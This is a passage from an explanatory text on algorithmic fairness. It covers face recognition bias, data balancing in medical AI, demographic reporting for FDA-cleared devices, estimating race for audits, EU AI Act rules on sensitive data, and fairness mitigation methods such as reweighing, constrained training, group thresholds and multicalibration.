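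Face recognition software decides whether two photographs show the same person. A false positive, which is a match between two different people, can let an impostor through a passport gate or make an innocent person a suspect. In 2019, NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reported that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. Some algorithms developed in China did not have the raised false positive rates for East Asian faces that were common in algorithms developed elsewhere. NIST suggested in its announcement that more diverse training data might help, but the study had not tested what caused the differences.

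Accuracy has improved greatly since then, but large relative gaps remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* summarises NIST's results from March 2025. Averaged over the ten best systems, the false positive rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. The top system's rate was about one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 and about one in 50 for West African women over 65.

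Some of these ratios are uncertain because the most narrowly defined groups contain fewer people, cameras and lighting vary between countries, and some photographs are labeled with the wrong name. The chief scientist of a leading vendor told the Federation of American Scientists that the difference between racial groups in practice is closer to a factor of 1.5, but the vendor has an interest in reporting a small difference.

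The evidence on whether training data cause the gap is mixed. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page lists under-representation in training as one possible cause of differences in false positives. Missed matches depend more on photo quality, and a larger training set would not correct poor lighting of dark skin at an airport, for example. Some leading systems have narrowed their gaps over successive versions, while others have stayed the same or got worse. Vendors rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders cannot tell what the successful ones changed.

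A face dataset with equal numbers of people from each group can still be unbalanced in other ways. BUPT-Balancedface includes equal numbers of Caucasian, Indian, Asian and African faces, but later analysis found that the Asian and Indian faces were consistently larger in the frame. *What Should Be Balanced in a "Balanced" Face Recognition Dataset?* (2023) found that other test sets described as fair or balanced also differed between groups on factors known to affect accuracy.

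### When balancing medical images helps

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, directly tested the effect of balancing groups in training data. They took models already trained on a general sample and trained them further on eleven datasets of equal size, in which one group's share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten. They repeated this for many ways of dividing chest X-rays, skin lesion images and online comments into groups.

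The effect varied widely. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether its further training included only older patients or none. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had not been trained on any from that source. Three common explanations did not predict which groups would benefit: how rare a group was in the original data, how poorly the model had performed on it, and how unevenly the disease was distributed within it.

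A better predictor was how differently the model represents the groups internally. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers before making its prediction. If two groups' numbers look alike among patients with the same diagnosis, what the model learns from one group also works for the other. Alloula and colleagues measure the difference by ε, which is 0 if the two sets of numbers have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They prove that, for models that share the same internal representation, changing the mix of groups can alter a group's accuracy by no more than

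2ε + the change in overall accuracy

In two large radiology models, this measure showed greater separation between images grouped by camera angle or procedure than between patients grouped by age, ethnicity or gender. As predicted, balancing the training data by gender or race had little effect, while balancing by angle or procedure raised average accuracy across the groups by 2 to 3 percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget could calculate ε first, then spend its money on balancing the data in the ways most likely to improve accuracy.

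The finding has limits. The ethnic categories were as coarse as white and non-white, so the models may still depend on how well the data cover particular groups within those categories. The skin-lesion experiments compared image sources, ages and parts of the body, but did not test skin tone, the most obvious concern for such models. Alloula and colleagues warn that others could misuse the result to avoid investing in data on marginalised groups.

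### When data from elsewhere make things worse

A hospital that has already trained a model on all its own records can get more training data only from elsewhere. *When More is Less* (2023) tested the effect of adding a second hospital's data, using four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnoses. In 43 per cent of settings, a model trained on two hospitals' data was less accurate for its worst-served group than a model trained on one hospital's data, even though the test covered both hospitals.

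The paper's explanation is spurious correlations. Suppose pneumonia is common at one hospital and rare at another, and their scanners produce slightly different images. A model trained on images from both can learn to use the scanner as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia. It will then tend to miss pneumonia at the second hospital and wrongly detect it at the first. Balancing the data so that pneumonia is equally common at both sometimes removes the shortcut.

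Rolf and colleagues found a similar effect in skin images. One study had supplied nearly half of the training images (7,401 of 16,965), all showing benign lesions. When they trained the model without those images, its AUC on images from the other studies rose from 0.890 to 0.905.

In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) looked for a way to choose helpful data in advance. Using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals, they trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, then added as many as 1,000 more from another hospital or the same one. At one hospital, data from any other hospital improved accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". At another, accuracy improved overall and for white patients but sometimes fell sharply for the other groups, even when the extra patients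 came from the same hospital.

No obvious rule for choosing a data source worked reliably. Tan and colleagues found no significant relationship between the change in a group's share of the data and the change in its accuracy. Choosing the source with the most patients from the group, or the one whose patients most resembled the hospital's own, did not help consistently either. Each test used only 400 patients, so some of the variation in results for small groups may be due to chance.

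A more informative measure was the difference between how often the model predicted an outcome in a group and how often it occurred. If 10 per cent of a group's patients have the outcome and the model predicts it for 20 per cent, the model must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of the group. Groups with a larger difference had lower accuracy. Adding data from another hospital can therefore make the model less accurate for a group by shifting its predictions towards that hospital's base rate. The best results came from combining new data with a correction to the model's scores.

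Collecting more data can also harm the people it describes. Rolf and colleagues warn that targeted collection can increase surveillance of a group or bypass its members' consent.

### Faithful data from an unequal population

Accurate, proportionate data can still produce a model that treats groups very differently, because the population itself is unequal. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard trained models to predict Californians' incomes from census variables such as age, education, sex and race. They trained one model on a miniature of the population, which kept its proportions, and another on a coverage sample, which included more people with unusual combinations of traits. Each sample had about 31,300 people.

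On a scale where 0 means identical distributions, the gap between the predicted incomes of white and Native American people was 0.240 for the miniature and 0.164 for the coverage sample. Training on data from all 156,532 available people gave a gap of 0.229, so five times as much representative data made almost no difference. The coverage sample narrowed the gap, but its mean squared error was about 5 per cent higher than the miniature's.

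Whether the wider gap is a fault depends on how the model is used. An economist who wants to describe incomes in California needs the sample that mirrors the state's population. An employer who used the same model to set salary offers would offer Native American applicants lower salaries, partly because employers had paid people like them less in the past. The coverage sample would reduce that effect but not remove it, and the employer would do better to base pay on the job.

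### What makers of medical devices disclose

A hospital that buys an AI product needs to know whether the developer tested it on patients like its own. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard cite an investigation of American studies that trained clinical models on patient data. It found that 71 per cent of the studies used patients from California, Massachusetts or New York, and that 34 states contributed no patients.

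The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence for each medical device it authorises, but these summaries rarely describe the patients. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices cleared between 1995 and 2023 and found demographic characteristics reported for 31 (4.5 per cent). In 13 of those 31, fewer than a fifth of the participants belonged to a racial or ethnic minority. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a similar review of 692 devices, which found race or ethnicity in 3.6 per cent of summaries and some demographic information in 22 per cent. The reviews evidently counted different things as demographic reporting, but both found very little on race.

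Demographic reporting is somewhat better for newer devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Of their summaries, 43.5 per cent gave patients' sex and 15.5 per cent gave race or ethnicity.

Buyers also need to know the results for each group, not just who took part. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that fewer than a third of the clinical studies behind approved devices included sex-specific data, and only a quarter addressed age groups. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI*, a review of radiology products, concludes that this lack of disclosure is a more basic problem than the choice of statistical method, since nobody can compare groups that a study does not report.

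A missing entry does not prove that a device works badly for anyone, and manufacturers may hold unpublished data. But many of the tests were too small to show whether a device works worse for some groups. Fewer than half of the devices cleared up to 2023 reported a sample size, and the median among those that did was 300 people. A group that makes up 10 per cent of patients would supply about 30 of them, and perhaps only a handful would have the disease.

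## Measuring gaps when group data are missing or groups are small

An auditor comparing groups has to know who belongs to which. Many organisations do not record this, and those that do often have data on very few people in the groups that concern them most.

### Why the data are missing

The law is one reason group data are missing. American credit card and car-loan companies must not discriminate by race, but they generally cannot ask applicants their race, as Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) explain in *Fairness Under Unawareness*. A narrow exception lets them ask if answering is voluntary and the answers are used only to check compliance. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. European organisations can therefore check for gaps between men and women more easily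 than between ethnic groups.

People also have reasons not to disclose their religion or ethnicity. The record can leak, and a later government can misuse it. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews. Applicants may also suspect that their answer will count against them. If people who decline to answer differ from those who agree, the measured gap describes only those who answered.

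Even a complete record can have the wrong categories. Until 2024, US federal standards counted people of Middle Eastern or North African origin as white, so an audit using those categories could not show how a lender treated these applicants. Someone with parents from two groups may fit both categories or neither. American forms have no category for caste, which matters greatly in India. French public bodies generally do not record ethnicity.

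### Estimating race from surname and address

American regulators and lenders often estimate race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It combines census figures on the racial make-up of people with a given surname and of people in a given neighbourhood. For each racial group r, the analyst calculates

weight of r = P(r | surname) × P(r | neighbourhood) / P(r)

and divides each weight by the total so that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent. For an invented applicant:

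| | Black | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Share of the neighbourhood | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Share of the country | 12% | 60% | 28% |
| Weight | 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Estimated probability | 74% | 24% | 2% |

If the same person lived in a neighbourhood that was 3 per cent Black and 90 per cent white, the probability of being Black would be 17 per cent. The formula assumes that surname and neighbourhood are independent within each racial group. This assumption fails if, for example, families from one country share a few common surnames and live near each other.

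The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau relied on BISG in a case that cost the car lender Ally $98 million in 2013. Republicans in Congress called the method junk science, and several studies found that it exaggerated racial gaps. Chen, Kallus and colleagues traced the exaggeration to the usual practice of assigning people to a group only if their probability of belonging to it is above a threshold, and dropping everyone else. They propose instead counting a person with a 74 per cent probability of being Black and a 24 per cent probability of being white as 0.74 of a Black applicant and 0.24 of a white one.

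Their simplest example has two neighbourhoods of 100 people. The rich one has 70 members of group A and 30 of group B, and the poor one has the reverse. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and no one in the poor one, so it approves 70 per cent of A and 30 per cent of B. An analyst who assigns everyone to their neighbourhood's majority group would conclude that the lender approves all of A and none of B. The table compares this lender with two others. The second, which is not from the paper, approves 90 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B in the rich neighbourhood, and 40 per cent of A and 20 per cent of B in the poor one. The third, which is from the paper, slightly favours B within each neighbourhood.

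| Lender | True gap in approvals | Estimate with a threshold | Estimate with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks only at neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Also favours A among neighbours | 40 points | 58 points | 23 points |
| Favours B among neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Weighting is exact for the first lender because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their group. Otherwise, the error in a group's estimated approval rate is

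error = −(average covariance of membership and approval within neighbourhoods) / (group's share of applicants)

For the second lender, this makes A's rate 8.4 points too low and B's 8.4 points too high.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, in which applicants had reported their race. The public data contain no surnames, so they inferred race from neighbourhood alone. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and the error grew as the threshold rose. A 90 per cent threshold also left 63 per cent of applicants unclassified. Weighting understated the gaps, because most people lived in areas where white applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours.

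Weighting is easier to interpret, but it understates the gap when a lender treats neighbours of different races differently, which is the behaviour a regulator most wants to detect. Reporting both the weighted and threshold estimates would at least show how much the measured gap depends on the method. The pattern may not hold for every group, since thresholds sometimes overstated and sometimes understated the gap between white and Asian applicants.

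An auditor needs to know only each group's share of the people approved and refused, not any individual's race. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) therefore uses "quantification" methods, which estimate these shares directly.

### The EU's permission to use sensitive data

The EU's AI Act lets organisations use special categories of data to detect and correct bias. The permission was originally in Article 10(5) and covered only providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems such as tools for hiring or credit scoring. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", replaced that paragraph with a new Article 4a, in force since 27 July 2026. The permission now also covers deployers, the organisations that use a system, and AI systems and models that are not high-risk. In these added cases, the suspected bias must be likely to harm health, safety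 or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination.

The European Commission had proposed to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary". Lawmakers kept the stricter wording, as the law firm Lewis Silkin notes in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The EU's data protection authorities had recommended this in January, according to the National Law Review. An organisation must also meet six conditions, which are essentially those of the old Article 10(5):

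- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and protects them with measures such as pseudonymisation.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
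- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The duty to look for bias takes effect later. Under the Digital Omnibus, the requirements for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In December 2026, a European bank that meets the conditions may use customers' ethnicity to test its credit model, but the AI Act does not yet require the test.

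The permission also leaves practical problems. A bank that never asked its customers about ethnicity has no data to analyse, and customers can refuse to answer if it asks now. The ban on access by other parties seems to prevent an outside auditor from working with the raw data. Deleting the data makes it harder to check a year later whether the bias has returned. The wider data rules may change too. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that on 21 October 2026 member states agreed their position on a separate "data omnibus", which would make more personal data available for training AI.

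### How uncertain a small group's error rate is

A small group gives a model few examples to learn from and an auditor few cases to test. Suppose the benefits office checks 50 correctly paid members of a group and finds that the model wrongly flagged 5 of them. The measured false positive rate is 10 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 22 per cent. If the true rate were at the bottom of that range, only 2.5 per cent of samples of this size would contain 5 or more false positives, and 5 or fewer would be equally rare if it were at the top.

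| Wrongly flagged | Correctly paid people checked | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 10% | 3% to 22% |
| 50 | 500 | 10% | 8% to 13% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 10% | 9% to 11% |

A measured gap between two groups includes the uncertainty in both groups' rates. If the model wrongly flags 5 of 50 people in one group and 10 of 50 in another, the second group's measured rate is twice as high, but the true rates could still be equal. The office needs nearly 700 correctly paid people from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10 and 15 per cent. A small audit that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of fairness.

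Groups shrink quickly when an auditor combines traits. Two sexes, five ethnic groups and four age bands make 40 subgroups. A sample of 2,000 correctly paid claimants would put 50 people in each if the subgroups were equal in size, but they rarely are. An ethnic group that makes up 3 per cent of the sample would have 60 members, or seven or eight in each combination of sex and age. If the model wrongly flagged none of eight people, the true rate of wrongful flags in that subgroup could still be as high as 37 per cent.

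Testing many subgroups also produces false alarms. If the model treated all 40 identically and the tests were independent, an auditor using the usual 5 per cent standard would have an 87 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" gap. A common correction divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests, but this widens the interval for 5 false positives among 50 people to about 1 to 30 per cent. All these intervals cover only sampling error. Errors in the labels or in estimates of people's race add further uncertainty.

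### Fair on each trait, unfair on the combinations

An auditor might avoid small subgroups by testing sex and race separately. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) show in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* how badly this can fail. In their example, half the population is Black and half white, and each half is evenly split between men and women. If the benefits office used a model that flagged exactly the Black men and the white women, the flag rates would be:

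| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A system can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex separately even when a claimant's combination of the two decides every outcome. This is an extreme case, but Kearns and colleagues found milder versions when they applied standard methods to real data. The review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often met their targets for single traits but missed them for combinations of traits.

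Nobody can demand equal treatment for every conceivable subgroup, because any imperfect model is unfair to the "group" of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore limit the test to subgroups that a chosen type of rule can define from protected characteristics. For each subgroup g, they require

(share of the population in g) × |flag rate in g − overall flag rate| ≤ γ

In the example, each combination contains a quarter of the population and has a gap of 50 points, which gives 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The version for false positive rates uses the share of the population that is both in g and correctly paid.

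Weighting by size makes the test possible with a reasonable amount of data. With d yes-or-no traits there are 2^d combinations, but the sample needed grows only in proportion to d. The weighting also gives small groups less protection. If γ is 0.01, a subgroup with a quarter of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 4 percentage points, one with 2 per cent can differ by up to 50, and one with less than 1 per cent has no protection.

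Searching the subgroups is the harder problem, because 18 yes-or-no traits already make 262,144 combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that the search is equivalent to the standard machine-learning task of predicting the model's decisions from protected characteristics alone. In the example, the rule "flag only Black men" matches 75 per cent of the decisions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, which shows that the model treats Black men differently. No known fast method is guaranteed to find such a rule in every case. Ordinary learning algorithms often do, but a badly treated subgroup may still exist when they find nothing.

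### Multicalibration

Hebert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2018) developed a similar idea for scores in *Multicalibration*. It requires scores to match real frequencies in many groups at once, including overlapping ones. For every group C in a chosen collection and every score s,

|P(Y = 1 | S = s, person in C) − s| ≤ α

The original definition allows a small fraction of each group to be exempt. Suppose the benefits office scores everyone's risk of being overpaid at 30 per cent. The true rate is 40 per cent for Black men and white women and 20 per cent for Black women and white men, with equal numbers of each. The score is calibrated for men, women, Black people and white people, but it is wrong by 10 percentage points for every combination of race and gender.

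The correction starts from an existing model and uses data that the model was not trained on:

1. Divide the scores into bands, such as 0 to 10 per cent and 10 to 20 per cent.
2. In each band, compare the average score with the actual frequency for every group in the collection.
3. If they differ by more than α for some group, shift the scores of its members in that band by the difference.
4. Repeat until no such difference remains, because a shift for one group can upset another that overlaps with it.
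5. Save the shifts and apply them in the same order to new people.

*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them All* (2024) points out that the original instructions omitted the last step, without which the corrections are no use for future cases. The process ends because every shift reduces the average squared error, which cannot fall below zero. For example, raising the scores of Black men, a quarter of the population, by 10 points reduces it by 0.25 × 0.1², or 0.0025. If there are too many groups to check one by one, a learning algorithm can search them for errors.

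Multicalibration does not equalise false positive rates, which still differ when base rates do. If the groups are defined by race or sex, the office also has to know each new person's race or sex to apply the shifts. American lenders cannot lawfully use this information in this way, and continuous use is difficult in the EU, which requires sensitive data to be deleted after a bias is corrected.

Multicalibration also needs more data than ordinary calibration. According to *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), the sample has to grow roughly with 1/ε³ to reach an average error of ε, compared with 1/ε² for ordinary calibration. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as much data instead of four. The faster growth applies when the number of groups increases as the target error shrinks, whereas 1/ε² is enough for a fixed number of groups.

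Correcting a model for multicalibration after training requires setting aside data that could have been used to train it. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) notes that a model trained on all the data is sometimes just as well multicalibrated as one trained on part of the data and then corrected. A developer can compare the two on a separate test set. Outside auditors have a different difficulty, because measuring how far an existing model is from multicalibration can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one, as *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows.

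## Methods for reducing a measured gap

After an audit finds a gap between groups, a developer can change the training data, the way the model learns, or the thresholds applied to its scores. Researchers call any such change mitigation. The benefits office, where a flag is a burden because it leads to an investigation, could try a well-known method at each stage.

### Reweighing the training data

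In the office's records, the base rate of overpayment is 40 per cent in group A and 20 per cent in group B. A model trained on them can learn to treat membership of A, or anything correlated with it, as a sign of overpayment. Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders proposed reweighing, which weakens this link by making some records count for more than others. A person in group g with label y gets the weight

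w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

P(g, y) is the share of records with that group and label, and P(g) × P(y) is the share expected if group and label were unrelated. Half of the 2,000 claimants belong to A and 30 per cent of all claimants are overpaid, so the expected share for overpaid members of A is 15 per cent. Their actual share is 20 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.15/0.20, or 0.75.

| | Records | Weight | Weighted count |
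|---|---|---|---|
| A, overpaid | 400 | 0.75 | 300 |
| A, correctly paid | 600 | 1.17 | 700 |
| B, overpaid | 200 | 1.5 | 300 |
| B, correctly paid | 800 | 0.875 | 700 |

Reweighting gives both groups a weighted base rate of 30 per cent. The office then trains its model as usual, except that an error on an overpaid member of B counts twice as much as an error on an overpaid member of A. The office needs to know people's groups during training but not afterwards. Amsterdam also used reweighting when it tried to build a fair welfare-screening model.

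Reweighing does not guarantee equal flag rates. It changes how many overpaid people each group appears to contain, but not the characteristics of its overpaid or correctly paid members. If more of A's correctly paid members are self-employed, and self-employment predicts overpayment, the model will still flag more of A. The weights also distort records that were accurate. If A's true base rate is 40 per cent and the weights lower it to 30 in the training data, the model will tend to underestimate A's risk and overestimate B's.

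### Training under a constraint

A more direct approach is to tell the training algorithm how large a gap it may leave. For demographic parity, the task becomes

minimise the error rate, subject to |flag rate in g − overall flag rate| ≤ ε for every group g

Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, showed how to do this with almost any ordinary learning algorithm by repeating two steps:

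1. Train a model to keep the total cost of its decisions low. At first, every error costs 1.
2. Measure the flag rates. If the model flags too many members of A, add a small charge for every flag in A and a matching discount for every flag in B, then train again.

Suppose the charge is 0.1. If a member of A has a probability r of being overpaid, the average penalty is 1 − r + 0.1 for flagging them and r for not flagging them, so flagging has the lower penalty when r is above 55 per cent. In B, where the penalty for a flag is reduced by 0.1, the cut-off is 45 per cent. The algorithm keeps adjusting the charges until further changes would barely improve the result. The final system keeps the models from all the rounds and picks one at random for each claimant.

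The developer can raise ε to allow a larger gap in exchange for fewer errors. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of summaries of mitigation methods, warns that the gap between two groups can be up to twice ε. One group's rate may be ε above the overall rate while the other's is ε below it, so an office that wants a gap of at most 4 percentage points should set ε at 2 percentage points.

The gap can also be larger among new claimants, because the algorithm checks the limit only on its training data. Agarwal and colleagues prove a guarantee that is looser for small groups. The extra gap it allows usually shrinks with the square root of the group's size, so a group must be four times as large to halve it. Their method cannot enforce predictive parity or calibration, which compare people who received the same prediction from the model.

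### Separate thresholds and random decisions

An office that cannot retrain its model, perhaps because a supplier owns it, can still change how it uses the scores. Hardt and colleagues proposed equalised odds and a way to achieve it by giving each group its own threshold and making some decisions at random. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) examines how this method affects people.

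Suppose the office's model is less accurate for B than for A. The office first works out the error rates that different thresholds would produce:

| | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Group A, strict threshold | 60% | 10% |
| Group A, lenient threshold | 80% | 20% |
| Group B, chosen threshold | 60% | 15% |

No single threshold for A gives both 60 and 15 per cent. The office can reach them by applying a lower threshold to a randomly chosen share q of A's members and a higher one to the rest, so that each rate is a weighted average:

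rate = q × rate at the lower threshold + (1 − q) × rate at the higher threshold

The higher threshold can be set so high that nobody reaches it. If q is 0.75, the office then applies the lower threshold and drops a random quarter of the flags. A's rates fall from 80 and 20 per cent to 60 and 15 per cent, the same as B's.

This does not help B. The strict threshold would also have caught 60 per cent of A's overpaid claimants, while wrongly flagging only 10 per cent of A's correctly paid claimants. The random rule needlessly investigates another 5 per cent of those correctly paid claimants. As Weerts and colleagues explain, moving a threshold cannot make the model better at telling B's members apart. If its predictions are worse for B at every threshold, equalised odds requires making them artificially worse for A.

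Two claimants with identical records can also get different results when decisions are random, and the office could give neither a reason. A possible defence is that chance affects only people with scores between the two thresholds, whose outcomes are uncertain anyway. Weerts and colleagues reply that the thresholds can be any distance apart. In the example, the draw applies to every member of A above the lenient threshold, including those who are almost certainly overpaid.

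As with the detention thresholds discussed earlier, setting separate thresholds implies a judgement about how bad each kind of error is in each group. If 25 per cent is the right threshold for A and a missed overpayment is equally bad in both groups, using 40 per cent for B treats a wrongful flag in B as twice as bad as one in A. That may be reasonable if members of B have long been investigated unjustly, but critics see it as holding the groups to different standards. The office must also know each claimant's group when it makes the decision, and the law on using this information varies by country and type of decision.

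### What a smaller gap costs in accuracy

Agarwal and colleagues compared these methods on four datasets of 7,918 to 60,420 people, with tasks such as predicting income, reoffending and bar exam results. Nearly all the methods narrowed the gaps considerably with little loss of accuracy, although the loss was larger in Dutch census data. Reweighing often left a substantial gap. Group thresholds brought the gap close to zero, but sometimes made more errors than constrained training did at the same gap. Constrained training generally matched or beat the alternatives, although Agarwal and colleagues developed that method themselves.

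Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, study metrics that compare one average across groups, such as the flag rate or the true positive rate. They prove that the best possible compromises between these metrics and the decision-maker's goals use group-specific thresholds on each person's probability of the outcome, whether the developer changes the data, the training or the final decisions. In the constrained-training example, the penalty of 0.1 was equivalent to thresholds of 55 per cent for one group and 45 per cent for the other. Wilms and Heitz also present a model that never sees group membership but applies different thresholds to the groups after training under a constraint, so a company that avoids explicit group thresholds may still be using them implicitly.

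Some of these optimal rules are hard to defend. A lender that wants approved borrowers in two groups to repay equally often could lower the repayment rate in the better-performing group by rejecting that group's safest applicants. Wilms and Heitz show that, for some metrics, the best compromise favours people with a lower chance of success over others in their own group.

A model built for Austria's public employment service offers a test outside the usual benchmark data. In 2018 the service began piloting a system that scored jobseekers' chances of finding work. Jobseekers with a better than 66 per cent chance of finding work soon were to get less support, because they supposedly needed it least. Those with very poor long-term prospects were to go to outside providers. Critics objected that the main model gave lower scores to women and to people without EU citizenship. The data protection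 authority prohibited the system in 2020, and a long court case followed.

Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, rebuilt the version for young adults from its published coefficients and used data on 678 jobseekers under 25 in Vienna. "Positive" means that the model predicts the person will find work, so they get no extra support. A false positive is someone who did not find work and would have been denied help. Young women in the sample found work more often than young men, and the model exaggerated this difference. The researchers also trained a new model on the same data and corrected both:

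| | Accuracy | Gap in positive predictions, women minus men | Gap in false positive rates | False positive rate for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 67% | 19 points | 19 points | 7% |
| Original, group thresholds | 64% | 2 points | 4 points | 11% |
| New model | 69% | 30 points | 23 points | 13% |
| New model, reweighing | 66% | 10 points | 9 points | 11% |
| New model, constrained training | 66% | 12 points | 0 points | 13% |
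| New model, group thresholds | 65% | 3 points | 3 points | 17% |

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of the methods improved fairness with only a modest loss of performance. But the original model had little performance to lose. About 66 per cent of the sample did not find work in time, so predicting that outcome for everyone would have been almost as accurate.

Group thresholds also narrowed the gap partly because more men would be wrongly denied support. Women made up a little over a third of those who did not find work, which implies that the original model would have wrongly denied support to about 19 per cent of these women and almost none of the men. With group thresholds, it would be about 14 per cent of the women and 10 per cent of the men. The overall rate of wrongful denials would rise from 7 to 11 per cent, but the test data covered only about 200 people, so this amounts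 to about five more people.

### When the correction does harm

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested separate thresholds for each group in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, law school, lending, health care and education. Two of the evaluations used the same law school records. Each case paired a dataset with a model, and a standard tool, ThresholdOptimizer, then set thresholds for demographic parity. The tool narrowed the gap in selection rates in 9 of the 14 cases where it started above 20 percentage points, but widened it in 3 of the 4 cases where it started below 5 points.

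The failures at large gaps were mostly measurement problems. Narla measured the largest difference between any two groups, and the COMPAS test data included only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. With groups of fewer than 30 people excluded, 13 of the 14 cases improved. In the remaining case, a model of students' results, the gap rose from 23.5 to 36.3 points. The tool had chosen its thresholds on the same records used to train the model, which had almost memorised them. When Narla chose the thresholds on separate records, the gap fell to 0.7 points.

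The evidence that the tool widens gaps that are already small is weaker. It comes from three cases in two lending datasets, and in one case the gap grew by only 0.1 points. The other two cases compared types of farm business, such as partnerships and corporations, and the gaps grew from 0.5 to 1.6 points and from 0.9 to 3.1 points.

The result for consumer loans was more worrying, because the correction nearly closed the gap by predicting default for many more borrowers. Here a "positive" is a prediction of default, which is a burden to the borrower. Before the correction, one model flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.8 times as often as the richest quarter. Afterwards, it flagged about 40 per cent of borrowers at every income level, up from under 4 per cent, although only 20 per cent of borrowers actually defaulted. A lender that followed these predictions would refuse far more poor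 applicants than before. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause, because the tool also changed what the thresholds were meant to optimise, and Narla did not separate the two effects.

Models that narrow the gap by similar amounts can also differ widely in how much accuracy they lose. On the law school data, three models each narrowed the gap by 96 or 97 per cent, but one lost 1 percentage point of accuracy and the other two lost about 15 and 16.

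### A gap that resampling hid

These comparisons all rely on recorded outcomes, which may be biased. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used data from an experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 American job openings. The applicants had comparable skills and experience but different ages. Employers called back 19 per cent of those aged about 30, compared with 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65. Without age discrimination, the rates should have been about the same.

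Sariola and colleagues trained models to imitate the employers, treating a callback as the positive, beneficial outcome. They then applied a common correction, randomly deleting rejected older applicants from the training data until both age groups had the same callback rate. Like reweighing, this equalises base rates. To test the result, they compared the two groups' false positive rates, meaning the share of applicants labelled as not called back whom the model would call back. A gap above zero favours younger applicants.

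| Training data | Labels used for the test | Gap, younger minus older |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Employers' decisions | 3.8 points |
| Resampled | Employers' decisions | −3.1 points |
| Resampled | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Judged by the employers' decisions, resampling seemed to have overcorrected and favoured older applicants. To repair these labels, the researchers estimated how much being younger would have raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They then changed the decisions that age was most likely to have influenced until both groups had the same callback rate. With the repaired labels, the model still favoured younger applicants. These results are for a random forest, which combines many decision trees. For a neural network, the gap after resampling was 9.5 points.

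The verdict changes because the labels differ for a good older applicant whom an employer rejected because of age. If the model calls this person back, the callback is a false positive under the employer's label but can be correct under a repaired one. Deleting other rejected applicants at random does not correct this applicant's label, and the model still learns from it.

The repaired labels are estimates, because the experiment shows roughly how many decisions should change but not which ones. The models also predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC below 0.6. Few employers have experimental data of this kind. The result is still a good reason to distrust a correction that an organisation has tested only against its own past decisions.

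### Levelling down

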